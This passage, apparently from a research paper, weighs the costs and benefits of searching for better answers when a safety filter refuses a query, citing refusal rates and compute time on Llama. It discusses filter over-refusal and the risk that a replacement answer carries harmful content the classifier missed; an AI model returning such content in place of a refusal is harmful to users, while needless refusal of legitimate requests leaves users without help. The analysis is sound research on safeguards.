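A company may see little benefit in searching for a better answer when its filter refuses a query. Anthropic's filter refuses only about 500 production queries in a million. Searching for better answers to all 500 at TSA's speed on Llama would take only 1.7 hours of machine time, so compute isn't the obstacle, at least for a model of that size. But the search could help only the users whose requests were legitimate, and each answer it returned in place of a refusal could contain something harmful that the classifier missed. The benefit should be larger where filters are less accurate or where refusing is itself dangerous.
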